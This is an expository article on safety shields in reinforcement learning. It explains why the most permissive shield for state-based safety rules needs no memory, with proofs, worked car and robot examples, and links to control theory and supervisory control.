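# Memoryless strategies for safety properties, and when a safety shield needs no memory of history

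## What are safety properties, strategies and shields?

A safety shield is a program that stands between a learning agent and its environment and blocks actions that could lead to harm. Shields are usually used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Such an agent may have to cause an accident to learn from it. Designers can penalize accidents so that the agent tends to avoid them, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, makes clear that training alone does not guarantee safety, even once it is over. A shield can stop a harmful action the first time the agent tries it, because its designers supply in advance a model of how the environment can behave and a rule about what must never happen.

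For a large class of safety rules, a shield needs no record of the agent's earlier steps. If harm means entering certain states, and the shield receives the current state, then that state alone determines which actions are safe. This result is well known and easy to prove, but it holds only under certain conditions, and stating them requires terms from reinforcement learning and game theory.

### Agents, environments and policies

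At each step of reinforcement learning, the environment is in some *state*, such as the tile on which a warehouse robot stands. The agent observes the state and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the *reward*. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shields, previously used in control systems, for learning agents. They represent the environment using the standard model, a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states (one of which is the starting state), a finite set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ of arriving in state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

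Nothing earlier than $s$ appears in that expression, so the state must include everything that affects what can happen next. For example, a car's state must include its speed as well as its position, because position alone does not determine whether the brakes will stop it in time.

The agent tries to maximise its expected *return*, the sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. A shield enforces its own rule regardless of how this affects the return.

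### The environment as an opponent

Probabilities matter much less when a rule admits no exceptions than when an agent wants a high average return. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet beside a stairwell, so that the action "forward" takes the robot to the next tile with probability 0.95 and down the stairs with probability 0.05. If the robot must never fall, a probability of 0.05 rules out the action just as 0.95 would. We can therefore drop the probabilities, keep only the list of possible outcomes, and imagine that an opponent chooses among them. If the robot can avoid falling whatever the opponent chooses, it can avoid falling whichever outcomes actually occur.

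This turns the MDP into a game for two players. Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn (2022), in *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later*, describe the game as moving a pebble on a graph. The vertices are the states of the system and the edges are the possible moves. Eve, who represents the controller, owns some of the vertices, and Adam, who represents the environment, owns the rest. Whoever owns the pebble's current vertex moves the pebble along an edge to the next one, and play continues forever. In a *safety game*, some states are bad, and Eve wins if the pebble never enters a bad state.

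The *winning region* is the set of states from which Eve can keep the pebble out of the bad states forever, whatever Adam does. It can be much smaller than the set of states that aren't bad. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The crash happens at the edge, but the car leaves the winning region earlier, when braking can no longer stop it in time, so a winning controller has to slow the car down before that point.

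Treating nature as an adversary makes a shield cautious. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, observe that such a shield blocks every action that leads to a bad state with positive probability, however small, and may block most of the agent's actions.

### Histories, strategies and memory

A *history* is the whole sequence of states and actions up to the present step. A *strategy* is a rule that chooses the next action based on the history. In reinforcement learning, a strategy is usually called a *policy*. Alshiekh and colleagues define a policy as a function from states to actions, while Heck and colleagues let it depend on the entire history and choose at random among actions. The wider definition is more useful here, because the claim that a strategy can ignore the past is trivial if strategies are not allowed to use it.

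A strategy in this wide sense can choose different moves after two histories that end at the same vertex. Since play never ends, there are infinitely many histories, too many to list a move for each, so practical strategies compress the past. Colcombet and colleagues describe this compression with a *memory structure*, a machine with a set $M$ of memory states, a starting state $m_0$ and an update rule $\mu$. Each time the pebble crosses an edge $e$, the machine moves from its memory state $m$ to $\mu(m,e)$, and the strategy picks the next move from the current vertex and the current memory state. A strategy has *finite memory* if $M$ is finite. It is *memoryless*, or *positional*, if $M$ has a single element, because the choice then depends only on the current vertex.

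In a small game from the same paper, Eve needs one bit of memory to win. Adam moves first and chooses the letter *a* or *b*. Eve then chooses *a* or *b*, and she loses if both letters have occurred. She wins if she copies Adam. But she is at the same vertex whichever letter he chose, so a memoryless strategy makes her play the same letter every time, and Adam beats it by choosing the other one. With two memory states, one for each letter, she can remember his choice and always win.

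### Safety and liveness

The distinction between the two kinds of requirement comes from the study of ordinary computer programs. In the 1960s Robert Floyd showed how to prove that a single-process program never stops with a wrong answer and that it eventually stops. Lamport later recalled that few algorithms for several processes running side by side were supposed to stop, so he had to generalize both properties. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) called the general versions safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something will not happen, and a liveness property requires that something must happen. His first example of safety is a buffer that holds up to $b$ messages between a writing process and a reading process. The number $n$ of messages in the buffer must always satisfy $0 \le n \le b$, so the writer never adds a message to a full buffer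 and the reader never takes one from an empty buffer.

These descriptions were informal. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave exact definitions of liveness and safety, the latter slightly different from a formalisation Lamport had published the year before. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences. $P$ is a *safety property* if, for every execution $\sigma$ outside $P$, there is some $i$ such that $\sigma_i\beta$ is outside $P$ for every continuation $\beta$, where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. The finite sequence $\sigma_i$ is called a *bad prefix*. No later states can undo the violation, and an observer could identify the step at which it occurred.

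A property is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. Termination is an example, because a program that has run for a thousand years may still stop tomorrow. "The server answers each request eventually" is also a liveness property, but adding a deadline makes it a safety property. If the server must answer within five seconds, a clock shows the violation as soon as the five seconds are up. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a designer can always separate the two parts of a requirement.

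Shields suit safety properties because every violation happens at a definite step, and a shield can act before it. A liveness property, such as a robot eventually reaching its charging station, is never violated at a particular step. A shield that takes over the steering at step 500 may have acted too soon, since the agent might have gone there on its own at step 501.

### Rules about states and rules about the past

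The definition by bad prefixes is broader than the phrase "something bad never happens" suggests. In a water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues, the level must never fall below 1 litre, and a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Both rules are safety properties because a finite recording of the tank is enough to prove a violation of either.

The two rules differ in the information needed to apply them. The rule about the level divides the tank's states into good and bad ones, and the gauge shows which kind the present state is. A rule of this form, "never enter these states", is a *state-based rule*, which the technical literature calls an invariance property. The rule about the valve is a *history-based rule*, because whether closing an open valve now would be a violation depends on when it opened, and looking at the valve does not show that. First-come-first-served,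 one of Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety, is also history-based, since whoever enforces it has to know the order in which the requests arrived.

This difference explains how safety games can need no memory, as textbooks state, even though Eve needed two memory states for the safety property of avoiding seeing both *a* and *b*. Colcombet and colleagues distinguish between safety conditions and safety objectives. A *safety condition* forbids certain edges of a given graph, which here is equivalent to forbidding states. A *safety objective* forbids certain sequences of labels, whatever graph the players are on. The textbook result is about safety conditions. Safety objectives are a much wider class, and some of them need memory. There is a similar ambiguity in research on reinforcement learning. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an earlier survey's notion of safe exploration, under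 which the agent never visits an undesirable state, covers only invariance properties.

### What a shield does

Heck and colleagues define a shield, in its most general form, as a function that takes a history and the agent's choice of action and returns a choice of action. Because the agent's policy is not an input, the same shield can work with a policy stored as a lookup table or a large neural network.

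A shield can be placed before or after the agent. A shield before the agent, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent a list of allowed actions at every step, and the agent picks one. A shield after the agent, which they call post-posed, checks the action the agent picked, passes it on if it is safe, and replaces it with a safe one if it is not. The choice depends partly on what the agent can accept as input. A preemptive shield requires an agent that can accept a list of options, as some learning algorithms can. A post-posed shield works even with an agent that has already been trained and has no information about the shield.

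The two kinds of shield are closely related mathematically, and Heck and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. A shield that replaces actions can be converted into one that offers lists by listing, for each history, the choices it would leave unchanged. A shield that offers lists can be converted into one that replaces actions by adding a fixed rule for what to substitute when the agent's choice is not on the list.

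A shield in either position must be safe, meaning that no agent behind it can violate the rule, and must interfere as little as possible. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a shield could ensure safety by keeping the warehouse robot parked forever, or avoid interfering by allowing every action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their construction meets both. It always leaves the agent at least one action, and it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could afterwards bring about a violation no matter what the agent did. The *most permissive shield* is the safe shield that allows every action any safe strategy could take. It never interferes with an agent that would have kept to the rule unaided.

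### The claim and its conditions

In a safety game with bad states, if Eve can win, she can win with a memoryless strategy. Colcombet and colleagues call this result folklore, and Bojańczyk proves it in a couple of paragraphs in a lecture note. The most permissive shield also needs no memory. It always allows the same actions in a given state, however the agent got there.

A shield needs no memory of history when the rule is state-based and the shield receives the current state, or at least enough of it to determine which state the model is in. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the shield then needs only a single working state, and the agent can learn from the state of the environment alone, as it would without a shield. The valve's rule is not state-based, so its shield must keep some record of when the valve last moved.

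The model must include everything the environment can do. If the wet floor is missing from the model, for example, the shield will let the robot drive past the stairwell. The model may also include things the environment can't do, but then the shield may block some actions unnecessarily.

Finally, the rule must allow no risk. Suppose it instead allows a probability of up to 0.1 of ever reaching a bad state. Heck and colleagues show that whether an action is acceptable can then depend on the risks the agent has already taken, so the same action in the same state may be fine after one history and too dangerous after another. Some shields for such rules are memoryless anyway. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to keep the computation manageable, so its shield ignores any risk the agent took on the way to the current state.

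## Why can bad states be avoided without remembering the past?

The proof uses a method for computing the winning region that works backwards from the bad states to find every state from which the environment can force the play into one of them. In each remaining state, the agent has an action that is certain to keep the play among the remaining states. It can take the same action every time it returns to that state, so it never needs to know how it got there.

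### Computing the winning region

For each state $s$ and each action $a$ available there, let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of possible next states. In an MDP, these are the states that $a$ leads to from $s$ with probability above zero. Every state has at least one available action, and every action has at least one possible next state, so play can always continue.

Let $B$ be the set of bad states. The computation builds a set of *lost* states, starting from $L_0 = B$. Each round adds every state in which all of the agent's actions are dangerous, in the sense that whichever one the agent takes, the environment can move the play into the set built so far:

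$$L_{k+1} = L_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a,\ \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \text{ contains a state in } L_k \,\}.$$

If there are finitely many states, the set eventually stops growing. Game theorists call the final set $L$ the *attractor* of the bad states. The winning region $W$ contains exactly the states outside $L$.

The same computation can also start from the states that a player wants to stay in, as de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007) show in *Concurrent Reachability Games*. It repeatedly removes the states from which the player can't be sure of staying among the remaining states for one more step. The states left form the largest set that the player never has to leave.

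### The car and the cliff

The car heading for a cliff can serve as a small worked example. The car is $d$ cells from the edge, with $d$ from 0 to 12, and has a speed $v$ from 0 to 3. At each step the driver changes the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves that many cells. If it is moving, ice may carry it one cell further. A distance of 0 or less means the car has gone over the edge.

In the first round, a car at speed 0 or 1 is in no danger, because the driver can choose speed 0 and a stationary car does not slide. At speed 2, the driver can slow only to 1, which may use up two cells, so the car is lost if $d$ is 1 or 2. At speed 3, the driver can slow only to 2, which may use up three cells, so the car is lost if $d$ is 3 or less.

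The second round adds the states with speed 3 and a distance of 4 or 5. Braking on ice would leave the car at speed 2 and 1 or 2 cells from the edge, and those states were already found to be lost in the first round. Staying at speed 3 is no better. The third round adds no states. From speed 3 and distance 6, for example, braking leaves the car at speed 2 and at least 3 cells from the edge, where it can still stop in time.

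So the lost states are those already over the edge, those with $d \le 2$ at speed 2, and those with $d \le 5$ at speed 3. The last two groups contain 7 of the 48 states in which the car is still on the road.

The driver can now work out which speeds are safe to choose by looking one step ahead. The next speed may be 1 only if $d$ is at least 3, since the car may lose two cells and must end at least one cell from the edge. It may be 2 only if $d$ is at least 6, since the car may lose three cells and must then have at least three left. It may be 3 only if $d$ is at least 10, since the car may lose four cells and must then have at least six left. Together with the limit on changing speed, this gives the following choices of next speed:

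| Distance | Now at speed 0 | Now at speed 1 | Now at speed 2 | Now at speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | lost | lost |
| 3–5 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | lost |
| 6–9 | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 10–12 | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

Suppose the driver starts from rest at distance 12 and always picks the highest speed in the table. On a dry road, the car moves to distances 11, 9 and then 7, where it arrives with speed 2. If it slides at every step, it moves to 10 and then 7, again arriving with speed 2. The two histories differ in length and amount of ice, but the driver has the same options from there. In both cases, the car comes to rest 2 cells from the edge.

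### The proof

The claim is that one memoryless strategy wins from every state from which any strategy wins, however much that other strategy remembers.

We first show that the environment can force a bad state from every lost state. Give each lost state a *rank*, the number of the round that added it, with rank 0 for the bad states. In a state of rank $k > 0$, every action has a possible outcome of lower rank, because otherwise round $k$ would not have added the state. If the environment always chooses such an outcome, the rank falls at every step and the play reaches a bad state within $k$ steps. Memory can't help the agent, because the environment has a reply to every action. The car at distance 5 and speed 3 has rank 2, and two icy steps send it over even if the driver brakes as hard as possible.

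If every action in a state $s$ of $W$ could lead into $L$, another round would add $s$ to $L$. But no further round adds anything, so $s$ has at least one action $a$ for which all of $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ lies in $W$. For each state $s$ in $W$, let $\sigma(s)$ be one such action.

If the agent starts in $W$ and follows $\sigma$, it is still in $W$ after one step, whatever the environment does. By induction, it stays in $W$ at every later step. Since $L$ contains all the bad states, $W$ contains none, so the agent never enters one.

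If some strategy wins from $s$, then $s is not lost, so it is in $W$, and $\sigma$ wins from it too. The rule $\sigma$ needs no memory because it assigns one action to each state. Any choice of suitable actions would also work. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) likewise states that any strategy that always moves from winning states to winning states is winning. For the car, both "always brake" and "always go as fast as the table allows" are winning strategies. The full table, which leaves the choice open, is the most permissive shield for this game.

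### Where the proof uses each condition

In the last step of the induction, we conclude that the agent has kept the rule because the play stays in $W$. This is valid only if the rule is state-based, meaning that a state is good or bad regardless of what came before. With a history-based rule, such as the one about the valve, there is no fixed set $B$ from which to start the computation.

The agent has to know its current state $s$ to look up $\sigma(s)$. The possible outcomes also have to depend only on that state and the action, since otherwise an action that was safe on the agent's first visit to a state might be unsafe on its second.

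"Whatever the environment does" covers only the outcomes that the model lists in $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$. If ice could carry the car two extra cells instead of one, a driver at distance 3 and speed 2 who followed the table and braked to speed 1 could still go over the edge.

Finally, the induction holds for any number of steps because each action is certain to keep the car in $W$. If each action did so only with probability 0.99, the chance that the car was still in $W$ after 100 steps would be about 0.37.

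### A goal that does need memory

A robot is at a junction with doors to rooms A and B. Both rooms lead back only to the junction. The robot's task is to alternate between the two rooms forever. It can easily do this with one bit of memory, which records the room it visited last. But a memoryless strategy has to choose the same door every time the robot is at the junction, so the robot never visits the other room.

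The proof fails for this task. If the robot can remember its last visit, it may go through either door at the start and still complete the task, so both doors keep it in a position from which it can win. But if it makes the same choice every time, it stays in such a position forever and never completes the task. This can't happen in a safety game, because the agent only has to stay in the winning region forever.

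Some goals other than safety also need no memory, but they leave the agent less freedom. If the robot only has to reach room A once, "take door A" is a memoryless winning strategy. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that memoryless strategies are always enough when a player can be sure of reaching a target. Their strategy picks actions that lower the rank, which here measures the remaining distance to the target. Avoiding losing positions is not enough for this goal, because the robot could go in and out of room B forever without reaching room A.

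### How long the computation takes

The simplest program rechecks every state in every round, which means examining every transition in the graph. There may be nearly as many rounds as states, so the running time can grow with the square of the graph's size.

A better program keeps a count, for each state, of the actions that still look safe. When a state joins the lost set, the program goes back along the transitions that lead into it. If the action behind a transition has not yet been crossed out, the program crosses it out and subtracts one from the count of the state where that action starts. When a state's count reaches zero, that state is lost too, and the program adds it to the queue. The program follows each transition backwards at most once, so the running time is proportional to the number $m$ of transitions, or $O(m)$. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the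 same bound for attractors in general. The car has 216 transitions from the states where it is still on the road, so a computer finds its table at once.

From the environment's side, this is a *reachability game*, in which a player tries to reach a target, here a bad state. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Games on Graphs*, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time algorithm for such games the book's most fundamental result.

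In practice, the graph may be enormous. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the computation needed for a shield grows exponentially with the number of state variables. One of their examples is a line of ten cars in which the environment drives the front car, and each of the others must stay less than 200 metres behind the car ahead without hitting it. Even if we measure distances in whole metres and speeds in steps of 2 metres per second, the line has more than $10^{32}$ joint states.

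Each car therefore gets its own shield, computed using only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. On the same grid, that is about 51,000 states. The first attempt failed because a car in the middle of the line had no winning strategy. It could not stop the car behind from running into it, and once damaged it could not control its distance from the car in front. The solution was to let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield of the car behind ensures. Removing that collision from the environment's possible moves was enough for a safe shield to exist. Across two case studies, the approach cut the computation from hours to seconds.

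### Infinite graphs

On an infinite graph, memoryless strategies are still sufficient, but the computation may not stop. For example, suppose a moving walkway has cells 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Cell 0 is bad, and the walkway carries the agent one cell towards it at every step. Round $k$ adds cell $k$ to the lost set, so the computation eventually reaches any given cell but never finishes.

The computation can also miss a lost state altogether. Suppose we add a platform from which the agent must step onto the walkway at a cell of its choice. Every cell is lost, so the platform is lost too. But after any finite number of rounds, the computation has not reached some of the cells, so the platform still appears to have a safe action. We would have to complete infinitely many rounds and then run one more to identify the platform as lost.

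This second problem does not arise if the agent has only finitely many actions in each state. Suppose no round adds the state $s$. Then after each round, at least one action in $s$ still looks safe. An action that stops looking safe never looks safe again, so with finitely many actions, at least one must look safe after every round. That action never leads to a state added in any round.

We can prove the theorem without rounds. Let $W$ be the set of states from which some strategy, with any amount of memory, avoids the bad states forever. Take a state $s$ in $W$ and a strategy $\tau$ that wins from it, and let $a$ be the first action of $\tau$. Whatever state $s'$ comes next, the agent can continue with $\tau$ as if the play had begun at $s$ and still avoid the bad states, so $s'$ is also in $W$. Every state in $W$ therefore has an action that keeps the play in $W$, and we can fix one such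 action per state, as before. Accordingly, Colcombet and colleagues state the result for graphs of any size.

Infinitely many states do not always cause difficulty. If the road to the cliff were infinitely long, the car's computation would still finish after two rounds, and the thresholds of 3, 6 and 10 would hold at every distance. But a designer needs a formula like these thresholds, because nobody can store an infinite table.

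### Control-invariant sets and safety filters

Engineers who design controllers for aircraft or power stations reached the same idea with different vocabulary. Their states are usually vectors of real numbers, such as a position and a velocity. The next state is $x' = f(x,u,w)$, where $u$ is the input that the controller chooses and $w$ is a disturbance, such as wind, that it does not. A set $C$ of states is *control-invariant* if, for every $x$ in $C$, there is an allowed input $u$ such that $f(x,u,w)$ is in $C$ for every possible disturbance $w$. (Many authors add the word "robust" when there is a disturbance.)

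The proof used the fact that $W$, the winning region, is control-invariant. It is the largest control-invariant set that contains no bad states. De Alfaro and colleagues show that a winning strategy in a game corresponds to a way of controlling the system, and that the winning states are the controllable ones.

A *safety filter* is the control engineering counterpart of a post-posed shield. It replaces any input that might take the system out of $C$, often with the closest input that is certain to keep it in $C$. For a car travelling at speed $v$ on a dry road with maximum braking $b$, the distance $x$ to the cliff must be at least the stopping distance $v^2/(2b)$. If $b$ is 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 40 metres at 20 metres per second and 90 metres at 30. A filter for this car needs the current distance and speed, but no record of the journey.

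Finding the largest control-invariant set can be very hard when states are continuous, because the backward computation may never finish, as it doesn't on the walkway. But the induction works for any control-invariant set without bad states, not just the largest. For example, an engineer can add 10 metres to the stopping distance and still have a control-invariant set. The filter will be just as safe, though it will brake earlier than necessary.

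The shield does have to filter the agent's actions, however. A *barrier certificate* is a function that proves that a system stays within a safe set. Some researchers have tried to train agents to respect one by including it in the quantity that training minimises. Brorholt and colleagues object that this only encourages safety and doesn't guarantee it.

### When both players move at once

In the car example, the driver chooses a speed before the environment determines whether the next stretch is icy. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) uses a safety game with the reverse order, in which the environment moves first and the agents respond. A memoryless strategy in this game depends on the current state and the environment's latest move. That move is part of the present situation, so using it does not count as remembering the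 past. If our driver could see whether the next stretch was icy before choosing a speed, then speed 1, which the table forbids at distance 2, would be safe there on a dry stretch.

De Alfaro and colleagues study *concurrent games*, in which both players choose at the same time and neither sees the other's choice. If the agent has to be certain of avoiding the bad states, the same algorithm works and still runs in linear time. An action is safe only if it is safe against every move the opponent might make, because an opponent who guesses the agent's choice can do as much damage as one who sees it. Choosing at random doesn't help, since every action the agent might pick has to be safe by itself. A shield that must exclude harm altogether can therefore treat a simultaneous move as if the environment had moved second.

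Randomising can help a player who has no move that is certain to be safe. In a game called left-or-right, Eve chooses one of two windows to stand behind, and at the same time a thrower chooses one to throw a snowball at. Neither window is certain to be safe, but if there is only one throw and Eve chooses by tossing a coin, she escapes with probability ½ whatever the thrower does. By contrast, when players take turns and there is no chance in the environment, the best probability a player can guarantee is always 0 or 1. But if left-or-right repeats until Eve is hit, a thrower who also tosses a coin hits her with probability ½ in each round, and so eventually with probability 1.

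According to a theorem in *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games* (2008), Eve always has a memoryless strategy in a concurrent safety game that achieves the highest probability of safety she can guarantee, though she may have to randomise. If the players take turns, she doesn't need to randomise, even when the environment behaves randomly.

Surprisingly, one weaker aim does require memory. In the game hide-or-run, which de Alfaro and colleagues adapt from earlier work, Adam hides behind a small hill and wants to get home. Eve has one snowball and wants to stop him. In each round, he hides or runs, and at the same moment she waits or throws. If he runs as she throws, she hits him and he never gets home. If he runs while she waits, he gets home. If he hides while she throws, she has no snowball left and he is out of danger. If he hides while she waits, they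 play another round.

Suppose Eve only wants some chance of stopping Adam, however small, against each strategy he might use. If she throws with the same positive probability in every round, he can hide until she has thrown. If she stops throwing after some round, he can wait until then and run. So she needs some chance of throwing in every round, but also some chance of never throwing. Throwing with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on works, because they add up to ½, which leaves at least a ½ chance that she never throws. But then she has to know which round it is, and no finite memory can count rounds without limit.

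This is consistent with the theorem about memoryless strategies. If Adam runs with a small probability $p$ in each round, he gets home with probability at least $1-p$, and he can make $p$ as small as he likes. The highest probability of stopping him that Eve can guarantee is therefore 0, and any strategy achieves that.

Even here, whether Eve needs infinite memory depends on what she may randomise. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) proves that two memory states are enough for this aim in every finite concurrent safety game if she can randomise her memory as well as her moves. In hide-or-run, for example, she can toss a coin before the first round and remember the result. On heads, she throws with probability ½ in every round until the snowball is gone, and on tails she never throws. Adam can't tell which plan she is following. If he hides forever, she may never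 throw, and if he runs in any round, she may throw in that round.

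## Why does one table of allowed actions serve every agent?

In a safety game, one table of allowed actions covers all the winning strategies, including those that use memory. A shield needs this coverage because it has to let any agent, including one that is still learning, do as much as it can without breaking the rule. A winning strategy tells only one agent what to do, so the existence of a memoryless one doesn't guarantee a good memoryless shield. For example, an agent that has to reach a goal also has a memoryless winning strategy whenever it can be sure of winning, but in general no table covers all the good ways to get there.

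### The table and its two guarantees

For each state $s$ in the winning region $W$, let

$$T(s) = \{\, a : \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

For each state $s$ in $W$, the table lists the set $T(s)$ of actions whose possible outcomes all stay in $W$. The driver's table of next speeds was an example. We already know that each $T(s)$ contains at least one action.

Every agent that starts in $W$ and obeys the table is safe. The induction for a single memoryless strategy still applies, because it uses only the fact that each allowed action keeps the play in $W$, so it doesn't matter how the agent chooses among those actions. The agent may choose at random, use the whole history, or be a neural network that training changes between steps. It stays safe even if a saboteur chooses its actions from the table.

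The table also blocks no action that a winning strategy could take. Suppose it blocks action $a$ in state $s$. Then $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ contains a lost state, and the environment can move there. As we have seen, no strategy wins from a lost state, however much the agent remembers. A winning strategy therefore never takes $a$ in $s$, whatever the history.

So the strategies that win from $W$ are exactly those that use only actions the table allows. An agent can still use memory to choose among allowed actions, for example to alternate between two safe corridors, but memory never makes another action safe. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, state the equivalent result that a strategy wins if and only if it never moves from a winning state to a losing one. Once the winning region is known, listing the forbidden moves takes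 one pass over the graph, so the whole computation still runs in linear time.

### Blocked actions that would have turned out well

A blocked action doesn't always end in harm. At distance 5 and speed 2, the driver's table allows only speed 1. A driver who stays at speed 2 on a dry road moves two cells and still has enough room to stop. If the road is icy, the car ends up 2 cells from the edge at speed 2, which is a lost state. Even then, if the next stretch is dry, the driver can slow to speed 1, arrive at distance 1 and stop there.

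Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, uses a play of this kind to criticise an earlier definition of minimal interference. Under that definition, a shield should allow any play that never enters a bad state, even if it passes through a lost one. No safe shield can do this, because a shield has to decide before it knows how the environment will move.

His own definition compares shields by the situations in which they interfere. A shield is *minimally correct* if it is safe and interferes with an agent only where every other safe shield would too. For safety games, he proves that the table $T$ is the only minimally correct shield among those that give the agent a list. His proof covers memoryless agents, but the argument above extends the result to agents with memory.

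If the environment behaves randomly and every possible outcome has probability at least $p$, an agent in a lost state of rank $k$ enters a bad state within $k$ steps with probability at least $p^k$, whatever it does. For example, if each step is icy with probability 0.1, a car at distance 5 and speed 3 goes over the cliff with probability at least 0.01. A rule that allows no risk forbids entering such a state, however small the probability. If the rule allows some risk, there may be no most permissive shield.

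A shield's designers often don't know these probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore choose their own when proving that their shield blocks no more than it must. They construct an MDP that fits the shield's model and makes all possible next observations equally likely, so every violation the model allows has positive probability.

### Merging shields

We can also get the most permissive shield by merging all safe shields. Brorholt and colleagues describe it as allowing an action in a state if at least one safe shield allows that action there.

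The merged shield is safe even though it allows sequences of actions that no single original shield would. For example, if one shield allows only left turns at a junction and another allows only right turns, an agent behind the merged shield can turn left on one visit and right on the next. Both turns keep the play in $W$, and from every state in $W$ the agent can still avoid harm forever, so it can safely switch plans at every step.

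A shield that enforces two rules at once should use a single table, computed by treating every state that either rule forbids as bad. Computing a table for each rule and allowing only the actions that appear in both can leave an agent with no allowed action. Suppose one rule forbids the red corridor, another forbids the blue corridor, and a robot comes to a junction with no other exits. The first rule's table allows only blue and the second's allows only red, so no action appears in both. In the single table, the junction is a lost state, so the shield turns the robot away before it gets there.

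### Choosing a replacement action

A shield placed after the agent must recognise unsafe actions and replace them with safe ones. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the designer fixes the replacement for each case in advance. For example, if a driver chooses speed 3 where the table allows only 1 or 2, the shield might always substitute 2. This needs no memory, because the replacement depends only on the current state and the action the agent chose.

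The agent can also submit a ranking of actions instead of a single action. The shield then picks the highest-ranked safe action, and uses its own replacement only if every action in the ranking is unsafe. This needs no memory either, because the shield uses only the current ranking at each step.

Any choice from the table is equally good for safety. Cano Córdoba proves that a shield is minimally correct whichever replacements the designer picks from the table, because they do not affect how often the shield must step in at the current state. The replacements can matter a great deal for the agent's task. If the shield replaces every unsafe request with "stop", a car whose driver keeps requesting too much speed may never move again.

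Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015, proposing to synthesise them automatically and attach them to running systems to enforce safety properties. A designer may also want to limit a shield's own interventions. For example, a shield that must hand back control after at most $k$ corrections in a row generally has to count them, which requires memory even if the safety rule itself is only about states.

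### Why a goal is different

Suppose a robot in a corridor of five cells has to reach a charger at either end. "Always go left" and "always go right" are both memoryless winning strategies. Merging them gives a table that allows both directions in cells 2, 3 and 4. A robot that goes left from cell 3 and right from cell 2 obeys this table at every step but never reaches a charger.

The merged table allows exactly the moves that keep the robot in a position from which it can still win. But a robot can make only allowed moves and still never reach a goal, like the one that kept going in and out of room B.

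A stricter table works. It allows only the move to the nearer charger in cells 2 and 4, and both directions in cell 3. Every robot that obeys it charges within two steps. But it blocks the move from cell 2 to cell 3, which is fine for a robot that always goes right. The table for "always go right" allows that move but blocks the move from cell 2 to the charger beside it. If we add the missing moves to either table, the robot can go back and forth again, so neither table is the most permissive one.

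A designer who still wants a table has to decide which actions are most important to keep available. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) treats this as an optimisation problem, in which a strategy incurs a penalty for the moves it blocks and the aim is to keep the penalty low.

Giving the shield memory doesn't produce a most permissive one either. Any shield may intervene too soon, as with the robot on its way to the charging station. Cano Córdoba proves this with an agent that can choose *a* or *b* at every step and must choose *a* at least once. Any shield that enforces this requirement overrides some agent that would have chosen *a* later without help, and a shield that waited longer would not have overridden that agent.

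### Supervisory control and permissive strategies

Control engineers studied permissiveness long before anyone used shields for learning agents. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed *supervisory control*, in which a supervisor watches a system such as a factory and disables some of its events. It can stop a machine from starting, for example, but a breakdown is uncontrollable. If two sets of behaviour are each safe whichever uncontrollable events occur, their union is also safe, so there is a largest safe set. The supervisor that enforces this set is the counterpart of the most permissive shield.

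Supervisory control also deals with goals, but it usually requires less than a guarantee that the system reaches them. A supervisor is *nonblocking* if, at every point, some sequence of events still leads to a completed task. Merging supervisors preserves this property too, so a most permissive nonblocking supervisor exists whenever any suitable supervisor does. But the robot in the corridor satisfies this property even while walking back and forth, because it could reach a charger at any time.

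For games, *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proposed comparing strategies by the sets of plays they allow. The paper uses *parity games*, which can express both safety and goals. Each state has a number, and in the usual version Eve wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, to require that a robot keeps returning to its charger, we give the charger the number 2 and every other state 1.

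They found that a parity game may have no winning strategy that allows all the plays of every other winning strategy. But there is always one that allows all the plays of the memoryless winning strategies, which they called *permissive*. In the corridor, one permissive strategy lets the robot set out in either direction but doesn't let it turn back. This strategy allows every memoryless way of reaching a charger, but it needs memory itself, because the robot may go left from cell 3 if it started there but not if it has just come from cell 2.

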